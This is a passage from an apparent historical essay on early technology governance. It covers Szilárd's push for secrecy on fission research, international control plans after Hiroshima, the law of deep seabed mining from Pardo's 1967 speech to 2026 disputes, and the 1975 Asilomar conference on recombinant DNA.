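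The later censorship is the strongest evidence of Szilárd's influence, though by then the war had given American physicists their own reasons for silence. In a 2015 study, Katja Grace judged that his success was limited or ambiguous at best, and that his efforts probably contributed to the censorship. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports Grace's finding.

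### How Soviet physicists read the silence

The censorship was easy to notice. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had so little new, non-secret research to print that it came out once a month instead of twice. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, the physicist Igor Kurchatov and his Soviet colleagues saw papers on fission disappear from the journal. They took this as confirmation of their suspicions about fission's military uses, and pressed Soviet officials harder to take the subject seriously.

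Kurchatov had already told his government in 1939 that fission might have military uses, but the silence made him and his colleagues surer that it did. A secrecy agreement from the beginning might have left no gap to notice. Szilárd's agreement took effect only after physicists everywhere had learned what to look for.

### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 Szilárd and Eugene Wigner, another Hungarian physicist, began to fear that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. They visited Albert Einstein, and Szilárd then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August. The letter said that a chain reaction might lead to a new kind of bomb and urged Roosevelt to support the research. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed a small committee. Szilárd still wanted to keep Hitler from having the only bomb, but he was now asking a government to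 speed up work that he had hoped to keep secret.

The letter helped to start the American programme, but probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Aidinoff and Kaiser count at least five countries where scientists had recognised that a weapon was possible and approached officials before the end of September 1939. The German education ministry held a secret meeting on military uses in April 1939, and British physicists were urging their government to secure uranium. Several groups had reached the same conclusion separately, so no single letter was necessary for governments to take an interest. The American effort also remained weak for more than two years after the letter. Britain was the first to start a concerted programme, after two physicists there worked out in 1940 that a bomb needed only an amount of one type of uranium that could feasibly be produced.

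The letter still shows how a warning can speed up what it warns of. To warn officials about a weapon, someone has to convince them that it can work, and officials who can restrain a weapon can usually also build it. Szilárd's warnings before the discovery of fission did no such harm because hardly anyone believed them. Warnings from more credible people are more likely to do good, but they are also more likely to speed up the weapon's development.

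Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, but the American programme continued. By then Szilárd was chief physicist at the Chicago laboratory that had built the first reactor, and he wanted to restrain the weapon he had asked for.

### Bohr and the Franck Report

Bohr had already urged Churchill and then Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open negotiations before the bomb was ready. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes", and neither leader took his advice.

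In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists, led by the German-born physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, sent a report to the War Department. The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly on the bomb for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other countries in an uninhabited place. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Szilárd also collected about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman, but Truman and his advisers went ahead, and on 6 August an American aircraft dropped the bomb on Hiroshima.

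The report was right that the monopoly would be short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, though General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, had usually said it would need twenty years. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace Truman's confidence in a long monopoly directly to Groves, who could dismiss opponents as ignorant because he controlled the secret information. The project's secrecy rules kept Szilárd and two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, from properly challenging the estimate. In 1939 Szilárd had wanted physicists to decide what stayed secret, but by 1945 Groves was deciding, and he used secrecy against Szilárd.

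### The Atomic Energy Act

The scientists had more success with domestic law. In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson Bill, which would have given the military a strong role in atomic energy. The army, Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer supported it, but most younger atomic scientists opposed it. About thirty of them went to Washington that autumn to lobby, speak on the radio and explain the physics. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission. In February 1946 news of a Soviet spy ring nearly reversed their progress, and Truman wavered, but in August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

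The Act also contained much that the scientists had not wanted. It made whole categories of nuclear information "born secret", meaning classified from the moment someone produces it until an official releases it. It also gave the government a monopoly on the materials that can fuel a bomb. In some respects the Act went further than wartime practice. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* points out that wartime press censorship was voluntary, and that in early 1946 the legal position of a publisher with a book on atomic physics was unclear. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that the new commission in many ways reinforced the army's procedures. The FBI and a congressional committee soon began investigating the scientists' organisation, the Federation of Atomic Scientists, for Communist sympathies.

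The scientists probably did affect the result, since a bill closer to the army's might well have passed without their lobbying. But their early start explains little of that influence. Few of the lobbyists had spoken publicly before Hiroshima, and Congress listened to them because their bomb had worked. The campaign also drew their attention away from international control. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that in 1946 American scientists put far more energy into civilian control at home than into examining their government's international plans.

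### Plans for international control

Those plans became more detailed as the prospects for agreement became worse.

| Date | Author | Main proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1944 | Bohr | Tell the Soviet Union, exchange information and negotiate common security | Churchill and Roosevelt rejected it |
| September 1944 | Bush and Conant | Share the science and let an international body inspect | No decision followed |
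| November 1945 | Bush | Share science, then accept UN inspections, then convert American bombs to peaceful uses | The State Department adopted a modified version |
| March 1946 | Acheson–Lilienthal committee | Give a UN authority ownership of all uranium and all dangerous plants | Baruch rewrote it |
| June 1946 | Bernard Baruch | Keep the authority but reduce its role, and punish violators without a veto | Ten of the twelve members of a UN commission supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
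| June 1946 | Andrei Gromyko | Ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and keep the veto | The United States rejected it |

Oppenheimer wrote most of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which was named after two American officials. He and his fellow consultants did not believe inspectors could reliably catch a government cheating in plants it owned. They proposed that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would be far ahead if the agreement collapsed. Countries could run their own power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or made useless for bombs.

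Denaturing doesn't work as the report assumed. The bomb already existed, and Oppenheimer knew more about the technology than almost anybody, yet he based part of the most careful plan of the period on this mistake. Collingridge's information problem evidently continues for some time after a technology first works.

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan to the United Nations, largely because Congress trusted him. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had added swift punishment for violators to the plan and removed the Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium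 and the state of its research, and that the plan would make it show both before the game began.

A fairer draft would probably have failed too. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had several causes and removing any one would not have prevented it. They think only very different circumstances might have brought success, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe.

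### Whether the proposals mattered

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable that for a few months the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had an official plan to hand them over to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1938. They attribute the plan to fear of the bomb, disgust with the war, the founding of new institutions such as the United Nations, and the prestige of the scientists. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened, but it closed quickly. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, and many officials had supported the negotiations mainly because they expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed.

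The opposing view is that the failure shows how little early ideas mattered once governments saw their security at stake. Aidinoff and Kaiser lean this way when they describe the scientists' "illusions of control" collapsing in the Cold War. This view seems closer to the truth about influence. Hiroshima made radical plans thinkable, which earlier memoranda had not done. The planners also didn't need a long head start, since Oppenheimer's group wrote its report between January and March 1946. Some of the report's ideas came to Oppenheimer from earlier discussions among scientists, but the two governments had reasons to reject almost any version of the plan.

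Bohr's proposal is harder to dismiss, because nobody tried it. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it in 1944, when Stalin's policy was less settled than a year later and the United States had not yet used the bomb. Any advantage of acting early was probably greatest then. However, Soviet spies had already told Stalin about the project, so he would have learned little from the offer except that his allies were willing to talk.

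### Classification and inspection

Nuclear information in the United States is still classified by default, which means it is secret until someone releases it. Congress kept this rule when it revised the Act in 1954 to let private companies into nuclear power. Szilárd's campaign gave American physicists practice in withholding results, but the rule owes more to the war, older military procedures and fear of Soviet spies. The Soviet Union also kept its programme secret, without a comparable campaign by its physicists. Lock-in probably helped the American rule survive, because officials risk their careers if they release a dangerous document but risk very little if they keep a harmless one secret.

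International inspection also survived. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* describes as much weaker than the body proposed in 1946. Bush and Conant had suggested inspections before the bomb existed, but so many later plans included them that the idea doesn't seem to have depended on any one author. The agency inspects plants and fuel that belong to governments and companies, an arrangement that Oppenheimer's group had judged inadequate.

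## The law of deep seabed mining, written before the industry existed

Lumps of metal ore, many about the size of a potato, lie on the deep ocean floor. In 1967 diplomats at the United Nations began discussing rules for mining them, believing the first mines were less than ten years away. Fifty-nine years later there is a treaty, an international authority with 172 member states and a draft code of 107 regulations, but nobody has yet mined the lumps commercially. Governments agreed on rules for seabed mining before the industry existed, whereas fission became a weapon before they had agreed on any rules for it.

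### The nodules and John Mero's forecasts

The British survey ship HMS *Challenger* found the lumps called polymetallic or manganese nodules in 1873. They contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt and lie 3,500 to 5,500 metres down, according to Broadus (1987). The richest known fields are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Mero (1977), in *Economic Aspects of Nodule Mining*, dates the idea of using the nodules as a source of metal to the early 1950s, about eighty years after their discovery, and cites his own proposal of 1952.

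The American mining engineer John Mero made the nodules look very profitable in his book *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965). He estimated that a ton would cost about $28.50 to mine, ship and process, and that the metal in it would sell for $40 to $100. According to Resources, an American magazine, he thought $6 million would buy a rig able to lift 5,000 to 10,000 tons a day. He predicted that companies would be processing 50 million tons a year by 1985, according to UNCLOS Debate's *Potential mineral wealth in seabed exceeds existing land deposits*. In *The Future Promise of Mining in the Ocean* (1972), Mero still expected the sea to become a major source of metals within a decade, and ocean mining to do serious damage to mines on land.

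Governments and journalists took this seriously. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, by 1970 the United States had paid for 40 exploratory cruises, Germany and France had launched 68, and the Soviet Union had launched about 100. Time's *Squeezing More Out of the Seas* repeated an estimate of 1.5 trillion tons on the Pacific floor, worth up to $200 a ton. That comes to as much as $300 trillion, more than the world economy now produces in a year, but nobody could have sold so much metal at anywhere near the going price. By Mero's own figures, an operation big enough to meet all American demand for nickel would also have produced three times as much manganese as the country used.

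Several consortia of mining companies tried seabed mining in the 1970s. One raised hundreds of tonnes of nodules in a 1978 trial, but metal prices fell and the consortia wound down. Mero seems to have been roughly right that the metal was there and that machines could reach it, but he was wrong about the cost. In 2014, the U.S. Naval Institute judged that nobody could yet recover and process seabed metal more cheaply than large mines on land.

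### Arvid Pardo's speech

Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, put the seabed on the General Assembly's agenda in August 1967 and introduced it on 1 November in a speech of more than three hours. A US congressman had already called the proposal "premature" and asked "why the rush?" Pardo answered, in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), that technology was opening up the ocean floor, that the countries able to reach it would take it, and that governments should consider international control "before events take an irreversible course". He called commercial mining "imminent" and took his figures for the nodules from Mero's book.

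Pardo therefore thought he was barely in time, not decades early. The congressman was right that there was no rush, at least about the mines themselves.

Pardo argued that unrestricted mining would hold down metal prices and hurt countries that depended on exporting metals. He also feared an arms race on the seabed, with missiles and submarine-tracking devices on undersea mountains. And he thought the existing law encouraged a land grab. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights over the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, and beyond that as far as they could exploit it, so states could extend their rights as their equipment improved. Most people assumed that the nodules belonged to "whomever gets them in his boat first", as Resources put it.

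His remedy was a treaty that would make the deep seabed the "common heritage of mankind". No state could own any of it, and an international agency, acting on everyone's behalf, would control what happened there. He estimated that the agency could take in about $6 billion a year by 1975, most of which would go to poor countries.

Someone other than Pardo would probably have raised the subject within a few years. In July 1966 President Lyndon Johnson had warned against a race to grab the land under the high seas and had called the ocean floor the legacy of all human beings. Odunton (2012), then head of the International Seabed Authority, said that no statement had had a greater impact on the rule of law in the oceans than Pardo's speech, but the Authority grew out of Pardo's proposal and has reasons to praise him. Pardo probably contributed by getting the subject onto the agenda in 1967, under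 a name that lasted. It may also have helped that Malta had no mining companies or navy to benefit from the result.

### From the speech to the treaty

The principle won acceptance quickly. The Assembly set up a committee in December 1967 and made it permanent a year later. By 1969 its lawyers were discussing "common heritage of mankind" alongside much older legal terms, though that November Japan's delegate regretted that they had not agreed on any general principles (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1678th Meeting*, 1969). In December 1969 a majority of the Assembly called on states not to mine the deep seabed until an international regime existed, over the objections of many industrial countries. A year later the Assembly declared the seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind. The United States and 107 other countries voted in favour, none voted against,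 and 14 abstained.

Negotiating the details took another twelve years, most of them at a conference that ran from 1973 to 1982. Pardo lost his post in 1971 after a change of government in Malta. Developing countries had a majority at the conference, and many of them saw the seabed as a chance to build a fairer world economy. *Statement made by Mr. P. B. Engo, Chairman of the First Committee* (1977) described the common goal as a new "international legal and economic order" for the oceans. Most of the economic terms that later caused trouble came from this period, not from Pardo's speech.

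The delegates also had false evidence that mining was close. In 1974 the press reported that the billionaire Howard Hughes had built an enormous ship to collect nodules. The CIA had invented the story to hide an attempt to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

The area that Pardo wanted to protect shrank during the talks. The resulting United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, gives coastal states the resources of the sea and seabed out to 200 nautical miles, and those of the seabed farther out where the continental shelf is wide. Nearly all the known offshore oil and gas fell inside those limits, and Pardo complained that little of value remained for mankind.

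This difference is some of the best evidence that writing rules early helps. Companies were already pumping offshore oil in 1967, and governments kept it for themselves, but nobody was mining nodules, and the same governments agreed at the same conference to hold them in common. The comparison is imperfect because most nodules lie too far out for coastal states to claim, so they would have been easier to share even if a few companies had been collecting them.

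### How Part XI would have worked

Part XI of the Convention covers the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which it calls "the Area". It created the International Seabed Authority, with an Assembly of all members and a Council of 36. It also created the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own and that would compete with private firms.

A firm that wanted to mine needed a member state to sponsor it. It had to survey an area big enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority would let the firm have one part and reserve the other for the Enterprise or a developing country, so each private applicant would pay to explore a site for a public competitor. The firm also had to promise to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it on the open market. Member states would finance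 the Enterprise's first mine, half with interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

To protect mines on land, Part XI limited seabed production for a period of up to 25 years, starting five years before the first mine opened. The limit depended on nickel. If N(y) is the trend value of world nickel consumption in year y, and P is the first year of commercial production, the ceiling in year y was:

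ceiling(y) = [N(P − 1) − N(P − 6)] + 0.6 × [N(y) − N(P − 1)]

Seabed miners could therefore supply five years' worth of past growth in demand, plus 60% of all growth after that. Suppose consumption is 100 units six years before production starts and grows by 3% a year. It reaches 115.9 units in the year before production starts and 119.4 in the first year of production, so the first year's ceiling is 15.9 + 0.6 × 3.5, or about 18 units, which is 15% of the world market. By the tenth year of production, the ceiling would rise to about a quarter of the market.

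A limit that generous only makes sense if people expected seabed mining to produce a huge amount of metal. At the 1.3% nickel typical of the best fields, Mero's 50 million tons of nodules a year would have yielded about 650,000 tons of nickel, close to what the world used each year in the early 1980s.

### The refusal and the 1994 agreement

The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, objected to the compulsory sale of technology, the production limits and the cost of the Enterprise. It also disliked a clause that let a later conference change the mining terms for every member, including those that voted against the change. In April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it and refused to sign. Britain and West Germany abstained and also refused to sign.

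Congress had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 as a stopgap during the talks, though it barred commercial mining before 1988. Several other industrial states passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight governments agreed not to license mining on sites already claimed by companies from another of the eight. Without Pardo and the UN majority, seabed mining might have been governed by a similar arrangement.

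The Convention needed 60 ratifications to enter into force and had them by November 1993, almost all from developing countries. Most of the states that could pay for the Authority or do any mining had not ratified. After four years of informal talks, governments adopted a second treaty in July 1994 that overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict.

| Matter | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
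|---|---|---|
| Legal status of the seabed | Common heritage of mankind | The same |
| The Enterprise | Runs its own mines, and member states finance the first | Begins with joint ventures, and states owe it no money |
| Technology | Firms must sell it to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or through joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling, and limits on subsidies |
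| Annual fee | $1 million from the signing of the contract | Nothing until production begins |
| Council votes | Large majorities decide | Groups of states with a special interest can also block a decision |
| Later changes to the terms | A conference could impose them on everyone | No such conference |

Germany joined the Convention in 1994 and Britain in 1997. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate has never voted on it. The United States has not joined, though in most matters it treats the Convention as customary law, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026).

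As a concession to Washington, the 1994 agreement guarantees the United States a seat on the Authority's Council if it ever joins. This guarantee still affects how the Council is filled. In July 2026, Italy took a seat on the understanding that it would step down if the United States became a member (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026).

Twelve years after the vote, governments removed most of the economic terms. They could do so with little disruption because no mine depended on the old rules, so nothing was entrenched in Collingridge's sense. An early rule may be easy to correct while the thing it regulates doesn't exist. This is consistent with Collingridge's advice but counts against the claim that early rules stay settled.

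### The two-year rule and the American route

The 1994 negotiators also worried that a hostile majority might block mining by never writing the detailed rules, so they added a deadline. If a state says one of its companies intends to apply for a mining contract, the Council has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider the application, and many lawyers think it must provisionally approve a plan that meets the Convention's general standards.

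Nobody used this clause for 27 years. Then in June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked it for Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The deadline passed in July 2023 before the code was finished. NORI did not apply, and the Council kept negotiating.

By then the Authority had issued rules for exploration but not for mining. Its Council finished a line-by-line reading of the 107 draft regulations in July 2025 without reaching agreement, according to Bottollier-Depois (2025), in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*. In March 2026 the Authority's head, Leticia Carvalho, wanted to finish the rules by the end of the year, partly in reaction to American policy, Grist reported in *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law*. That month's session did not resolve profit sharing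 or liability for damage, according to Koch (2026), in *Deep Sea Mining In 2026*. After the July session, the talks were due to continue into 2027. Most companies with exploration contracts are doing the work they promised, but many are spending much less than planned, which they blame on the missing rules.

Opposition to mining has also grown. By the end of the July 2026 session, 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause until scientists know more about deep-sea life and the damage mining would do. Some other members want mining to start soon.

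The Metals Company took another route in March 2025, when its American subsidiary said it would apply under the 1980 Act. On 24 April President Trump signed an executive order to speed up such permits. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, began to let companies apply for exploration and mining at the same time. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the subsidiary applied the next day for 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, including parts that its Nauruan and Tongan sister companies hold under contracts with the Authority.

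Most members of the Authority regard this as illegal. The Authority asked its contractors to disclose any possible breach of their obligations, and the two sister companies took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court the Convention set up for such cases. In July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to explain its inquiry properly. The Metals Company described these in *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026) as the Chamber's first decisions in a dispute between parties under Part XI. Later that month the Authority extended NORI's exploration contract, according to PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) (Naoero is Nauru's own name for itself).

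NOAA has certified the exploration part of the American application. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) complains that the agency withheld documents from the public. Van Dyke, a commentator who favours mining, reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that a senior NOAA official promised in November to issue the first commercial mining permit within 12 months. The same month, the US government auctioned more than 31 million acres of seabed off American Samoa for $6 million. Only two companies attended, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump administration sells first deep-sea mining leases for 19 cents an acre* (2026). The Authority does not govern those waters, which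 are American, but the price suggests that bidders are much less sure of the profits than Mero was.

### What the early debate fixed

Delegates still call the seabed the common heritage of humankind, and both opponents and supporters of mining use the phrase. Greenpeace says that unilateral miners threaten the common heritage, while governments that want mining say that mankind cannot benefit from metal nobody collects. The Authority has also lasted, and in July 2026 its members unanimously reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in the Area.

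This is partly because states still agree with the rules and partly because leaving is hard. The Convention allows no reservations, so a state that wanted to escape Part XI would have to give up the rest of the treaty, including its provisions on shipping lanes and fishing zones. Few governments would consider seabed mining worth that loss.

The presumption that mining will happen has also survived. The debate in the 1970s was mainly about who would run the mines and who would get the money. The resulting institution exists to "organize, regulate, and control" mining, and the Convention requires it to protect the marine environment while doing so. Countries that want a moratorium therefore have to seek it from a body whose main task is to license mining, under a treaty that sets a deadline for the rules. A pause is still possible, as the missed deadline of 2023 showed. But if the conference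 were meeting for the first time today, with 46 governments already asking for a pause, delegates might well begin by asking whether to mine at all.

The early debate did not settle the terms, which governments rewrote in 1994 and are still negotiating. It also did not bind the United States, which voted for the principle in 1970, when doing so required no sacrifice, and rejected the terms twelve years later. If NOAA issues a permit, American miners will work outside the Authority's control in an area that the General Assembly declared common property with no votes against.

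The rules incorporated the wrong forecasts. The production ceiling was based on an expected boom, the $1 million annual fee was based on the expectation that production would soon follow exploration, and the Enterprise depended on expensive mines paying for themselves. The 1994 agreement removed or postponed most of this. The surviving parts include the Enterprise, which RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) lists as "still in development", and an unfinished commission meant to study the effects on countries with mines on land. The expectation of large revenues to share has also persisted, though in July 2026 a delegate warned that mining might earn the Authority "little money".

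The same forecasts probably helped Pardo get a hearing. Delegates accepted an unusual principle within three years because they believed companies were about to take the seabed. If they had known nobody would be mining it in 2026, few governments would have spent fifteen years negotiating over it, and Pardo's speech might have had as little effect as Fleming's warning about resistant microbes.

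## Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference of 1975

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined together from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists in California learned to make it with enzymes that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. One of these enzymes leaves "sticky ends" (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*), so two pieces of DNA cut with it can join even if they come from different species. Biologists could then put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. By mid-1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford, Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, and their colleagues were using *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, to copy DNA from a frog.

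The biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 were discussing a method that already worked in their own laboratories, whereas Szilárd in 1933 and Pardo in 1967 spoke about things that nobody was doing yet. Only the method's uses were still in the future. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) noted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that there had "as yet been no practical application". The first medicine made this way, human insulin, went on sale in 1982, and genetically modified crops reached shops in the mid-1990s. The biologists first called for restraint in 1974, about a year after the research began, eight years before the medicine and about twenty years before the crops.

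### A moratorium that people obeyed

The alarm began in 1971, when Paul Berg's group at Stanford was preparing to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory worried that the altered bacteria might infect the people working with them. Berg couldn't rule this out and called off the experiment in early 1972. The microbiologist Norton Zinder later recalled that many of those entering the field were biochemists who had never learned how to avoid infecting themselves.

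Other scientists shared Berg's worry. In 1972 Andrew Lewis, a government scientist who had made hybrid viruses, asked his superiors whether he had to send samples to laboratories that might not handle them safely. In June 1973 scientists at a conference heard Boyer describe his method and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. If Berg had said nothing, somebody else would probably have raised the subject within a year or two.

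The Academy asked Berg to form a committee, which published an open letter in July 1974. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. It admitted that nobody had demonstrated any actual danger.

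Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compared it with the physicists' attempt at secrecy in 1939. Berg's committee had the standing that Szilárd had lacked, because it acted for the National Academy and its eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They also asked for less than he had, since their moratorium covered only some experiments and they expected to review it within months.

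### The four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, experts on its hazards, and people chosen by the session chairmen, but did not seek official government representatives. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) includes an account by one of "four nonscientific participants", whose job was to warn the scientists how severely society would punish them if a dangerous organism escaped.

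Working groups had drafted proposals in advance. The organisers combined these into a provisional statement at the end of the third day, and on the last day participants debated each section and voted on amendments by show of hands. A large majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with suitable precautions. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organisers' document.

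### Matching experiments to containment

The statement's main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. It set out four levels.

| Level | Main precautions | Examples of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols | Joining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, if nothing suggests extra danger |
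| Moderate | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory than outside, weakened bacteria | Copying DNA from animal viruses, or random pieces of DNA from mammals and birds |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria | The riskiest experiments that add harmful traits to a microbe |

The participants wanted to postpone some experiments, even at the highest level of containment. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

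Weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Air filters and airlocks keep microbes inside a building, while weakened bacteria do little harm if they escape because they are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, the NIH later required strains in which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive there. A dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria per millilitre, so one spilled millilitre would leave about ten survivors, and ten litres would leave about 100,000. This is one reason to treat large cultures as riskier, even of a weakened strain.

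The NIH had set up the advisory committee that the 1974 letter asked for, and the committee first met right after the conference. The NIH announced its guidelines on 23 June 1976 (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). Aidinoff and Kaiser call the Asilomar recommendations the "backbone" of these guidelines. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. Researchers had to follow them to keep their NIH funding.

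In less than two years, Berg and his colleagues got nearly everything they had asked for. Some guidelines would probably have appeared without the conference. A British working party had reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before the meeting, though the Berg letter had prompted its work. The guidelines' reliance on weakened bacteria is better evidence that the conference mattered, because participants used unscheduled workshops there to work out how to build them. The NIH might have thought of this anyway, but it would probably have taken longer.

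### What the organisers left out

Grace reports that the organisers explicitly excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. They had some reason to leave out weapons, since a treaty banning biological weapons was about to take effect, on 26 March 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the Soviet Union, which had joined the treaty, secretly ran a large weapons programme in which scientists engineered pathogens to resist antibiotics, work similar to the experiments the 1974 letter had asked researchers to avoid. A discussion at Asilomar would hardly have stopped the Soviet programme, though it might have made Western biologists more alert to the possibility of such work.

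The Asilomar conference left out human genetic engineering, but the public debated it anyway. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* finds that Americans often saw recombinant DNA as the arrival of the human engineering that people had argued about since the 1960s. In 1975 the *New York Times* wrote that the technique brought closer an idea associated with "armies of obedient slaves". Leaving the subject out let the conference avoid a difficult argument, but it also left scientists with no agreed position when human gene editing became practical forty years later.

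How the conference handled wider social questions is harder to assess. The organisers' report lists a session on "ethical and legal concerns", and the summary statement warned of serious problems from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut, 2015) therefore overstates its case when it says that the organisers excluded ethics from the agenda and that industrial use did not enter the discussion. But the summary statement left those problems for later and offered no process for dealing with them.

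Jasanoff and colleagues make a stronger case about crops. Participants at the conference planned for organisms escaping from a laboratory, not for modified crops that farmers plant outdoors on purpose. American regulators approved such crops with little public notice, and activists sued to make the regulators carry out environmental reviews that the law already required. Elsewhere, protesters destroyed test plots, shoppers boycotted modified food and governments restricted imports from the United States. Jasanoff and colleagues see these disputes as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had closed.

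That probably gives one meeting too much importance. Genetically modified soya from America arrived in Europe in 1996, the same year the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from beef. European shoppers would have been suspicious whatever biologists had discussed in California two decades before. Still, a system designed around containment offered little guidance on organisms meant to be released.

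### The dispute over Asilomar

Admirers of Asilomar say that scientists acted before anyone was hurt, kept the public's confidence and avoided clumsy laws. The National Library of Medicine roughly agrees, crediting the guidelines with preventing problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. Berg wrote in 2008 that the conference had let geneticists push research to its limits without endangering public health.

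Critics see the same history as a successful defence of scientists' independence. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the participants "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky and the historian Susan Wright later argued that treating the subject as a matter of laboratory safety left molecular biologists in charge, because they were the ones who knew about laboratories. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the conference's real legacy is scientific self-governance rather than any specific rule, and that this preserved scientists' autonomy in the short run but made the public distrust them later.

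These views are partly compatible. The narrow framing may explain why a few people could agree on detailed rules in four days. Cambridge, Massachusetts, was an early test of whether it had also won the public's trust.

### The Cambridge hearings

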